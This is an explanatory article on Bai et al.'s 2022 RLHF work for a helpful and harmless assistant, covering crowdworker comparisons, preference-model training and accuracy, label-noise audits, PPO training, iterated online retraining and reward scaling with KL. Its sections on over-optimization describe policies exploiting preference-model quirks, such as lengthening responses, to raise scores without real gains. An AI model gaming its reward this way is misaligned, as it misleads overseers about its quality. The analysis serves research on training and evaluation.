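# Bai et al. 2022, "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback": methods and results

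## How crowdworkers' choices became a preference model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, based on the text so far. Developers first pretrain it by running it on a very large body of writing and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to improve its predictions. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but pretraining doesn't favor useful replies over useless ones. The model may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

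Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a further stage. People compare pairs of the model's responses. A second model, the preference model, learns from those comparisons to score responses, and the first model then learns to produce responses that score highly. In April 2022 the AI company Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes using this method to train general-purpose assistants of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless. OpenAI used a similar procedure for InstructGPT, from a month earlier, but did not train for harmlessness and used no preference model larger than 6 billion parameters.

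The procedure starts from a pretrained model that already behaves somewhat like an assistant. Paid crowdworkers talk to it and choose between its responses, and their choices become the training data for the preference model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a model, then trains the assistant, called the "policy" at this stage, to score well on the preference model. Crowdworkers then talk to the new policy and choose between its responses, which provides data for the next round.

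The assistant-like starting model came from context distillation, a step that used no human preference data. Anthropic already had a prompt made of sample dialogues in which an AI answers helpfully, honestly and harmlessly, and a plain model behaves better with this prompt. Bai and colleagues placed the prompt before a large amount of text, half from the pretraining corpus and half from StackExchange questions and answers, and recorded the probabilities that a 52-billion-parameter model gave to the 50 most likely next tokens at each point. They then trained models to give the same probabilities without the prompt. The resulting models perform about as well as the prompted model and leave the whole context window free for conversation.

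### Two responses at a time

Bai and colleagues reasoned that human feedback would help most where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They used conversation because it meets that description and can accommodate almost any text task. A worker typed a message, saw two responses (from the same model or from two different ones), and picked one. The conversation continued from the chosen response, with a new pair at each turn. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

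For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice, answers or edits and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to elicit harmful responses, such as help with planning a bank robbery, a practice known as red-teaming. They picked the *more harmful* of the two responses, and training treated the other as the better one. This let workers push each attack as far as possible, but it also left a gap in the data that caused problems later.

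Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight.

The researchers also gave workers no fixed definition of "helpful" or "harmful" and left them mostly to their own intuitions, but they did provide some guidance. In the written instructions, they told workers that lying isn't helpful, asked them to check specific claims, and warned them that the model often invents websites and statistics. In one example, a question about the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, a response that quoted $317 counted as terrible because the model had no way of knowing the price. The best response said that the model didn't know, then offered a rough estimate. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers on Slack. They still did not expect much fact-checking,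 and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

The workers came from two online marketplaces, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Upwork. On MTurk, the researchers invited US-based workers with the "Masters" qualification. They then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and listed those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied as regulars. They did not select workers for agreement with anyone else's choices. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well, and writing is much easier to spot-check than judgment. Vetting on Upwork was similarly light.

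The regular group had around 30 people, about half from each marketplace, so the crowd working on helpfulness was small. A larger pool of MTurk workers mainly did red-teaming. Of the 28 regulars who answered a demographic survey, 19 described themselves as white and none was older than 54.

The comparisons fall into three tranches, according to which models wrote the responses:

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
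|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled 52B model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, showing the best of (usually) 16 responses as scored by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The first two tranches together form the "static" data, which most of the experiments use. The right-hand column is uneven because, as better models came into use, workers kept comparing their helpful responses but almost never their responses to attacks. The preference model therefore learned about harm almost entirely from the responses of the earliest and weakest assistant.

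### From choices to scores

A preference model is a language model retrained to output a single number. Bai and colleagues trained seven of them, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Training had three phases. The first was ordinary pretraining on text. The second used a large set of ready-made comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so that the model had already learned to rank texts before it reached the much scarcer human data. The third used the crowdworkers' comparisons, at a tenth of the second phase's learning rate and in a single pass, since repeated passes encourage a model to memorize its examples. To score a response, the model reads the whole conversation up to and including that response, then outputs the score at a special marker after the final word. The earlier turns serve only as context.

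No worker ever supplied a score. The numbers come from a rule that ties them to choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the exponent is −1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A two-point gap gives 88%, and a three-point gap gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores from two different preference models can't be compared directly.

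Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, give the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. If the model scores the preferred response one point above the other, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point below, the loss is 1.31. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, and the push is larger when the model gave the recorded choice a lower probability.

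Bai and colleagues also report results as chess-style Elo scores, which they compute from how often workers prefer one model's responses to another's. A difference of 174 Elo points equals one point of preference model score, so a model rated 174 points above another should win 73% of comparisons. Their main text gives the win fraction as 1/(1 + 10^(Δ/400)) without defining the sign of Δ. The formula is correct only if Δ is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. With the more natural reading, the model's rating minus the opponent's, a model rated 174 points higher would win only 27% of the time. The likelihood formula in their appendix has the correct signs.

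### How well the scores predicted choices

Accuracy here means the share of held-out comparisons in which the preference model gives the higher score to the response that counts as better. It rose roughly in line with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size, so that each doubling added about the same amount. For the helpfulness data Bai and colleagues fit

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

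where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the data buys about one percentage point and doubling the model about half a point. The first figure agrees with an estimate that Shen and colleagues cite for an earlier dataset of summaries, 1.1% per doubling. The trend is no general law, though. It was less regular when helpfulness and harmlessness data were mixed, and when Bai and colleagues trained preference models on that same summary dataset, the curves changed character somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

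The constant in the formula is 72%, the accuracy with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. Even a preference model that large fails to predict the workers' choice on more than a quarter of the pairs.

Some errors are expected even if the model's probabilities are right, because a model that gives 60% to a close call should be wrong on 40% of such calls. This property is called calibration. To test it, Bai and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by the gap between their scores and checked how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the observed rates closely matched the predicted probabilities. A model trained on the mixture was slightly under-confident, meaning that the preferred response had the higher score somewhat more often than the gap implied. Calibration matters because the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning.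 With good calibration, a given gain in reward should correspond to a known gain in how often people prefer the result. This relationship applies only to responses like those in the training data, and it weakens once a policy has been trained extensively against the score.

When the researchers tested the preference model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Similarly, their final preference model reached 74% accuracy on the base tranche, 70% on the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% on the online tranche. They explain that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the data contain few of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model, so the decline alone does not show that high scores are inaccurate. The shortage of examples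 is more worrying, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward high scores.

All these tests use the workers' own choices as the answer key. The researchers also tested the preference model on an outside standard, the HHH evaluation (for "helpful, honest, harmless"), a set of comparisons that Anthropic had built the year before. The model got 86% right. Google's researchers had reported a mean human score of 75% on the same set, so Bai and colleagues describe their result as well above mean human accuracy "in a sense". The qualification is justified because Anthropic staff built the test and a mean doesn't show how well the careful raters did. The researchers also used a public collection of conversations with chatbots in which people had labeled each reply harmful or not. The preference model gave the harmful replies clearly lower scores, even though they came from quite different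 systems.

In three comparisons from the HHH set, the preference model strongly favored the worse response. Each time, that response was fluent, thorough and misleading, while the better one honestly admitted ignorance. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. The better response apologized for not knowing and suggested trying Google, but the model strongly favored a long explanation of the Electoral College that gave the total number of electors as 270. There are 538 electors, and 270 is the number needed to win.

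Bai and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers wrote the misleading answer by hand, whereas the preference model had trained only on model-written text, so the example was probably unlike its training data. That may fully explain the result, but a model that had correctly learned the habits of workers who seldom checked facts and often rewarded dead links would probably give the same result.

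### How good the choices were

Anthropic's researchers checked label quality afterward on about 320 held-out comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects; Shen and colleagues quote 76% for the summary dataset and 73% between annotators for InstructGPT. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The 320 pairs may have been unusually hard, since the preference model's own accuracy on them was several points below its average.

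If every pair has a right answer, and crowdworkers and researchers each find it independently with the same probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 63% then means p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, which gives p ≈ 0.75. On that assumption, about a quarter of each group's labels are wrong, not 37%. But many pairs may have no right answer. The two responses usually came from the same model or closely related ones, and Shen and colleagues found many more near-identical pairs in this dataset than in UltraFeedback, a widely used alternative.

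Other projects filter workers by agreement, but Bai and colleagues did not. They tried having workers review one another's conversations and found the resulting scores misleading. Workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement because they faced harder choices, and the models kept changing while agreement was being measured. Instead, the researchers collected a large and varied dataset, hoping this would be about as worthwhile as collecting a smaller, carefully checked one. Their evidence for this is indirect: the training worked without elaborate quality control.

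Random errors in the workers' choices pull a preference model's probabilities toward 50% without reversing them, so its ranking of responses can survive a good deal of noise. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels and found that models trained on this dataset kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy. The low end of that range is not far above chance. For a model with a best accuracy of 72%, keeping 79% means being right only 57% of the time, and random guessing would keep 69%. In the same experiments, flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback cut the calibration error roughly in half. Good calibration shows that a preference model's probabilities match how often workers chose each response, including their errors, but it isn't evidence that they chose well.

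Anthropic released the comparisons, which became a standard dataset under the name HH-RLHF, so other groups have since examined them. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a manual and automated audit, reports gaps in coverage, conceptual failures and quality problems in the content of the conversations. Two audits from 2026 examine the labels, and their headline figures look very inconsistent.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate label noise at 39%. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The public training set holds 160,800 comparisons, exactly half of 321,600, so the samples seem to be single responses, each labeled good or bad on its own. The workers, however, chose the better of two responses. The better response can still be poor,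 and a classifier that evaluates it alone will then contradict the label "good" even though the worker's comparison was correct.

Pan and colleagues' other figures fit this reading. The figures are between 1% and 6% for the three datasets they describe as using absolute ratings, compared with 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for a dataset of paired Reddit replies. The 39% is close to the 37% disagreement between researchers and workers, but this is probably a coincidence.

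The other audit, by Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, 2026), counts comparisons. For each of the 160,800 pairs, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and measured how showing one of these as an example changed a language model's probability for the recorded choice. Another language model then judged the 8,500 most anomalous pairs, each alongside the similar pair that contradicted it most. It found a contradiction in 41% of these cases, for a total of 3,873 flawed records. In one from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks about driving, and the recorded preference is for a response that suggests a trial drive over one that suggests a bus.

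The 3,873 records that Song and colleagues flagged make up 2.4% of the dataset, but they searched only part of it. Their control group is a better guide to the whole dataset. The judge faulted 14.9% of 1,490 randomly drawn records, and 19.7% of a smaller random sample. These rates depend heavily on the judge. Its instructions ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas workers on the helpfulness task had to pick the more helpful response, so some "flawed" labels may be faithful answers to the question workers were given. When Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to judges from three companies, all three agreed on only 48% of them.

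Their retraining experiment is a more practical measure of how much the flawed records hurt accuracy. They trained a model directly on the comparisons twice, once with the data as released and once after reversing or deleting those records. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.5% to 69.0%.

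## Training with PPO and weekly retraining

During reinforcement learning, workers don't read the policy's responses, and the preference model's score is the only measure of their quality. If the score is wrong, training can reinforce bad responses. Bai and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways and collected new comparisons from workers every week to address it.

### One training step

Each step begins with a prompt, which here means a conversation that ends with the user's turn. The policy starts out as the context-distilled model. It writes one response of at most 128 tokens, and the preference model reads the conversation and the response and outputs a score, r_PM. The total reward is the score minus a penalty:

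r_total = r_PM − λ · KL

KL divergence, or KL, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. Each response the policy writes has one probability under the policy and another under the starting model. KL is the average, over many responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy changes.

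The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to a model that already writes sensible text. But Bai and colleagues set its coefficient λ to 0.001, and KL usually stayed below 100. At a KL of 100, the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the score, which is the gap between two responses when people prefer the better one 52.5% of the time. A barely noticeable improvement would offset it. Bai and colleagues concede that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

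PPO then updates the policy. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, set out the usual version, which treats each token as an action. A learned value function estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the response, and the advantage, A, is an estimate of how much better a token turned out than expected. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximizes the average of

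min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Bai and colleagues used ε = 0.2, so the clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. For a token with an advantage of 1, making it 10% more likely raises the objective from 1 to 1.1. Making it 20% more likely raises the objective to 1.2, and larger increases don't raise it further. For a token with an advantage of −1, cutting its probability below 80% of the old value doesn't improve the objective further. If an update mistakenly makes this token 50% more likely, the objective is the full −1.5, without clipping, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back down.

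Clipping limits how much the policy changes from one batch of responses to the next. It doesn't tie the policy to the starting model, so the policy can move far from it over many batches. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when ρ is exactly 1, and matters mainly when PPO reuses responses. Bai and colleagues used each sample once in their main comparison of model sizes, twice in the robustness tests and four times for the online models. More reuse usually made training more stable.

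Bai et al. set the learning rate to 1% of the pretraining rate and did not discount delayed rewards. They also left out the entropy bonus, an optional reward for keeping the policy's output varied.

The researchers got 137,000 prompts by deleting the responses from the static comparisons. They got another 369,000 by showing a large language model about ten good human queries at a time and having it write more. Almost three quarters of the prompts were therefore machine-written, but the policy learned about equally fast from both kinds. The policy always wrote a single response at the end of an existing conversation, so it was never trained to carry a conversation through several turns of its own.

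### Checking one preference model with another

A policy can raise its preference model score by writing responses that people prefer, or by writing kinds of responses that the model scores too highly. Over-optimization occurs when further training keeps raising the score without producing responses that people like better.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how large the effect can get. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against preference models (which they call reward models) of the same size, and used two 8-billion-parameter preference models as a stand-in for true quality. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in preference-model score had no matching gain in the stand-in's ratings. Those ratings leveled off but did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues credit to the KL penalty.

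Their evidence for that explanation is weak. In the main runs, with λ at 0.005, the ratings fell from their peak by 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations. In an exploratory run with λ at 0.001, the value Bai et al. used, they fell by 0.067, within the same range. Stricter penalties kept the fall to 0.007 or less, but each was tested in only one run. The two projects also scaled their rewards differently, so the same λ may not have the same effect in both.

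Bai and colleagues first tested for over-optimization without human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. They split the static comparisons into halves of about 70,000 and trained separate preference models on each. They then optimized policies against a preference model from one half and also scored them with a preference model from the other. To make the two sets of scores comparable, they subtracted each model's mean score on a common set of held-out samples. If a policy is improving in quality, both scores should rise. If it is exploiting quirks of the first preference model, its score under the second should lag behind.

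The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for training gave the policy a higher mean score than the other model. The 150,000 figure may not apply to the main runs, because responses in this experiment had at most 32 tokens, a sentence or two.

Bai and colleagues repeated the test with policies of all seven sizes, training them first against a 52-billion-parameter preference model and then against preference models of their own size. They conclude that larger preference models are more robust. The best evidence is that policies trained against small preference models eventually scored badly on the largest one. They also note that larger preference models separated the seven policies more widely, but this is weaker evidence because a preference model can distinguish policies well and still be easy to exploit.

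More training data also helps. When Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 64 responses, 42% of the score gain had no matching gain in quality for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000.

Bai and colleagues warn that the split-half test is not conclusive because the two preference models may make the same mistakes. Both learned from the same crowd's preferences, and two models of the same size probably also started from the same pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) supports both the test and this warning. In some cases, optimizing against one reward model brought no improvement as scored by another trained on the same data, so a second model can reveal this kind of failure. But some exploits still worked against ensembles of reward models because all the members had similar error patterns.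 Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Pretraining has a lasting effect on which responses a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Two preference models built on the same base would tend to share such a bias, so comparing them would not reveal it.

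Reward models trained from different base models can still make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Reward models from two families scored responses that adopted the wrong answer about the same as responses that didn't, so comparing the two reward models would not have revealed the problem. The larger stand-in models rated the responses that adopted the wrong answer 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower.

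Anthropic's workers seldom checked facts, so preference models trained on either half of their choices could easily both reward confident errors. For this reason, 150,000 samples is best read as the latest point at which over-optimization began in that experiment.

### Checking the score with people

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in the training of their final online models, then computed Elo scores from the crowdworkers' choices. The policy improved significantly during training, but by much less than the preference model had predicted.

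Bai et al. suggest three causes. One is that the predictions came from prompts where the policy added a single response to a conversation written by other models, whereas in the live tests the two models being compared wrote all of the assistant's turns. Another is that score gaps may not add up. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, A should lead C by four and win 98% of the time, but the real rate is probably lower. The third is that the preference model overrates the policy's responses.

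To separate these causes, Bai and colleagues calculated the Elo scores in two further ways. First, they used the preference model's average scores on the workers' actual conversations. The improvement calculated this way was much smaller than the improvement on held-out prompts, so the change of conversations (a distributional shift) explains a significant part of the gap, though they don't give a percentage. This part of the gap appears in the preference model's own scores, so it doesn't show that the preference model and the workers disagreed about any response.

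Bai et al. also used the preference model to select a winner in each of the workers' comparisons, then computed Elo scores from those selections. This gave about the same result as using average scores. The remaining gap between the model's selections and the workers' choices is the best sign that the model mispredicted what people prefer.

Averaging scores across prompts can also produce a shortfall, even if the preference model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a new policy leads the old one by three points on half of the prompts and trails by one point on the other half. Its average lead is one point, which converts to 174 Elo points and a predicted win rate of 73%. But it would win 95% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second, or 61% overall, which converts to only about 78 Elo points. The size of this effect depends on how much the lead varies from prompt to prompt. Bai and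 colleagues do not list this explanation, but it could account for some of the shortfall that the distributional shift does not explain.

### Retraining on the newest responses

Bai and colleagues attribute the preference model's unreliability at high scores to a shortage of good responses in its training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar explanation, but argues that standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited training data of the same kind. Ideally the reward model would be retrained after every policy update, but that takes too much computation.

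Iterated online RLHF is a coarser version of the same idea:

1. Train the best policy possible and deploy it to the crowdworkers.
2. Collect comparisons of its responses, which should lie toward the top of the score range.
3. Add them to all the earlier comparisons and train new preference models on the total.
4. Train new policies against the new preference models, then start again.

This brought in about 4,400 comparisons a week for about five weeks. In each round, the researchers retrained the preference models and policies from scratch, so a new policy did not directly carry over its predecessor's flaws. This differs from the usual meaning of "online" training, in which one model keeps learning as data arrive.

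The new data risked being too uniform. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of responses a policy gives, and comparisons between nearly identical responses are of little use for training a preference model. To limit this, the researchers deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds. This also let them compare the models during the process.

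The final preference model scored the online responses highest on average, followed by the rejection-sampling responses and then the base responses. But its accuracy fell from 74% on base data to 67% on online data. Bai and colleagues are optimistic about the harder choices between online responses because they believe these give the preference model finer distinctions to learn, though lower accuracy alone doesn't show this.

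Workers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on static data. But the online policies were trained using about 20% more comparisons, their training reused each sample more often, and their preference model could process conversations twice as long. Any of these differences might have helped, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment.

Bai et al. trained two preference models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only base comparisons, and the other used a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the base, rejection-sampling and online tranches. They then used each model to train a 52-billion-parameter policy for helpfulness only, with identical settings. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture's preference model.

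This rules out dataset size and training settings as the explanation. It doesn't show that the online data made the difference, because the mixture contained as much rejection-sampling data as online data, and responses picked as the best of 16 would also have filled in the upper end of the range. A third run, trained only on base and rejection-sampling data, would have separated the effects of the online and rejection-sampling data.

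Bai and colleagues say that the pool of workers also changed over the project and that its quality probably improved, so the later tranches may simply contain better choices. The people who judged the two policies were probably also more like the later workers than the earlier ones. The prompts differed too, because each policy trained on model-written prompts plus those from its own set of comparisons.

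### Later tests of retraining

In a simulation, a fixed model can replace the crowd workers, so the labeler doesn't change between rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model as the labeler. In the first round, the labeler's rating of the policy collapsed once KL passed about 200. In later rounds, the gap between the reward model's scores and the labeler's ratings shrank. Gains leveled off after about three rounds for most methods, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

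Wolf and colleagues' comparison of methods helps answer the question that the controlled experiment left open. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, but it also gives later reward models more data. When they trained the fourth reward model only on the newest comparisons, the policy still did much better than in the first round. The amount of data and the labeler were the same, so the improvement came from comparing newer responses.

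They also found that restarting the policy from its original state each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. Bai and colleagues had likewise pooled all their data and restarted the policy. But the policy in the simulation was more than a hundred times smaller than theirs, and its labeler was perfectly consistent, so the three-round limit may not apply to large models and human workers.

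Retraining can take several rounds to correct a particular fault. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested this on a bias that RLHF amplifies. After each round, the experimenters collected responses to 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and retrained the reward model on the old and new data together. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth. Retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, and this lowered the policy's win rate somewhat.

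Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested retraining on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. One method collected all its comparisons from the starting model. Another followed Bai and colleagues' approach and retrained the policy and the reward model from scratch after every 25,600 choices. Two more updated both models after every 64 choices. All three methods that refreshed the data did much better than the one that collected it once. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter intervals help more, but that retraining from scratch each time soon takes too much computation.

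Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to perform as well as training on 200,000 choices between the starting model's responses. Fresh data doesn't explain all of this tenfold reduction, because the method also selected the pairs of responses for which its reward model's predictions were least certain. The simulator that supplied the choices also judged the final policies, so the result shows how efficiently a policy can learn a given set of preferences, but not whether those preferences are mistaken.

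Other studies of "online" training generate new responses as the policy changes but do not update the model that judges them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. A fixed reward model chose the pairs. With pairs written before training began, the policy won 53.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following with an AI judge. It won 83.1% with new pairs from the current policy at every step, and 81.6% with a refresh every ten steps.

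*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, reports the opposite. DPO on a fixed set of pairs produced a lasting improvement in the policy, while the online version stayed close to the baseline throughout. The paper's explanation is that the policy learned to exploit the biases of a fixed reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Their policy's responses grew longer, which raised their reward model's scores, so they corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

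Neither result directly tests Bai and colleagues' remedy. PPO always trains on the current policy's own responses, so even their "static" policies were online in this narrower sense. Their weekly retraining added new human judgments of the policy's responses, which a fixed reward model lacks.

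## How reward grew as the model moved from its starting point

In their over-optimization tests, Bai and colleagues found that the preference model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL for much of training. All their RLHF runs showed this pattern. When they trained policies of different sizes against the same preference model, larger policies started with higher scores, but each policy gained about the same amount for a given rise in √KL.

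In symbols, for a policy π and a starting model π₀, KL is

KL(π‖π₀) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where E averages over the policy's responses y. With natural logarithms, a KL of 8 means that the policy makes its typical response about e⁸, or 3,000, times as likely as the starting model did. On a √KL line, doubling the gain in score takes four times the KL.

### Why a square root

Bai and colleagues explain the line by considering a small change to the policy, of size δ. KL is zero when the two models are identical and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum at the starting point and grows as δ² nearby. Nobody had optimized the starting model for the score, so there is no reason for the score to be at a peak or a trough there, and it changes in proportion to δ. The score therefore grows as √KL.

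Suppose a model chooses between two responses with equal probability, and one scores a point higher than the other. Raising the better response's probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.1 to the average score and produces a KL of 0.020. Raising it to 70% instead doubles the gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the KL to 0.082.

Because reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model for much of training, Bai et al. inferred that most of RLHF training makes only small changes to the model. But very large changes can also produce a linear relationship.

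Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to the problem of maximizing the average score minus λ times KL. The best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where r(y) is the response's score and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that distribution by e^(r/λ) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is σ²/λ higher. The KL between the two is σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

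gain = σ√(2·KL)

With σ = 1, a KL of 2 gives a gain of 2, and a KL of 8 gives a gain of 4. After a gain of 4, the policy's average response scores higher than all but about 1 in 30,000 of the starting model's responses. This is a large change, but the policy is still exactly on the line, so the line doesn't show that the policy stayed close to its starting point.

Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2020 results for rejection sampling on summaries. They suggested that reinforcement learning might change a policy in much the same way as rejection sampling from the starting model. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves under fairly general conditions that the KL of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 for best-of-16. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages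 about 1.77, while the maximum from the formula above is 1.92 at that KL, so best-of-16 achieves 92% of the possible gain. Best-of-n is impractical for reaching a much higher KL, since a KL of 20 would take more than a billion samples per response.

### Forecasts and upper bounds

If the lines for different model sizes are parallel, a developer could train a small model, measure the slope, and add a large model's starting score to forecast the large model's results. Bai and colleagues offered this as a conjecture. This method would predict the score at a given KL, but not how far training can go before it becomes unstable or over-optimizes. The evidence was least reliable for the small models. Some of their runs became unstable and ended early, probably because the preference models were trained only on responses from 52-billion-parameter models.

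Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found some evidence that the lines for different policy sizes are not parallel. To avoid the expense of human judges, they treated the score from a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. They compared only two policy sizes, and the policy with 6 billion parameters gained less true reward than the one with 1.2 billion. The gap between the training score and the true reward was almost the same for both, so the larger policy's training score probably rose less too.

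Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward at each KL. Mroueh later proved a limit of this form. If the starting model's scores are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL), however it is trained. Distributions with fatter tails allow larger gains, in some cases by an extra amount proportional to KL.

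This proves that a √KL ceiling exists, but the line that a PPO run follows could lie well below it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gap. They first derived the exact gain of the best policy. Taking logarithms of its formula gives log(π/π₀) = r/λ − log Z. Averaging this over the policy's responses, then over the starting model's responses, and subtracting the second average from the first leaves

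gain = λ · [ KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π) ]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Their claim that this result "disproves" √KL scaling is too broad. In the Gaussian case, both KL terms equal σ²/(2λ²), so the formula gives σ²/λ, which equals σ√(2·KL). The best policy in that case also reaches the earlier √KL limit, which they say no policy can achieve.

Their formula shows that no single √KL law holds for every kind of reward. Suppose a response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the starting model is correct 10% of the time. A policy that is always correct gains 0.9 at a KL of 2.3, and a higher KL can't raise the score further. The theorem describes only the best possible policy, so it doesn't contradict what Bai and colleagues saw in their PPO runs.

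Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real methods with the optimum by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize and a 7-billion-parameter model to respond safely. Best-of-n came close to the optimum at every KL they tested. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, stayed well below it, even in the best run from a wide search over settings. If this also holds for larger models, the line in Bai and colleagues' plots is not the upper limit they guessed it might be.

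It also means the Gaussian formula can't fully explain that line, because the formula assumes the best policy. Gao and colleagues report that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so √KL grew steadily. This may help explain the line, because any score that also rises steadily with each step will follow a straight line against √KL. They add that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting reward, so they advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

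Monteiro Paes and colleagues forecast gains another way, without training runs. They sample responses from the starting model, score them, and weight each by e^(r/λ) to estimate the best possible gain and its KL. In their tests, this usually took fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. PPO may achieve much less than the estimated gain.

### The preference model's score and true reward

These results concern the score that training maximizes. Gao and colleagues measured what happened to true reward. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized policies against the proxies. Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold score followed

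R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

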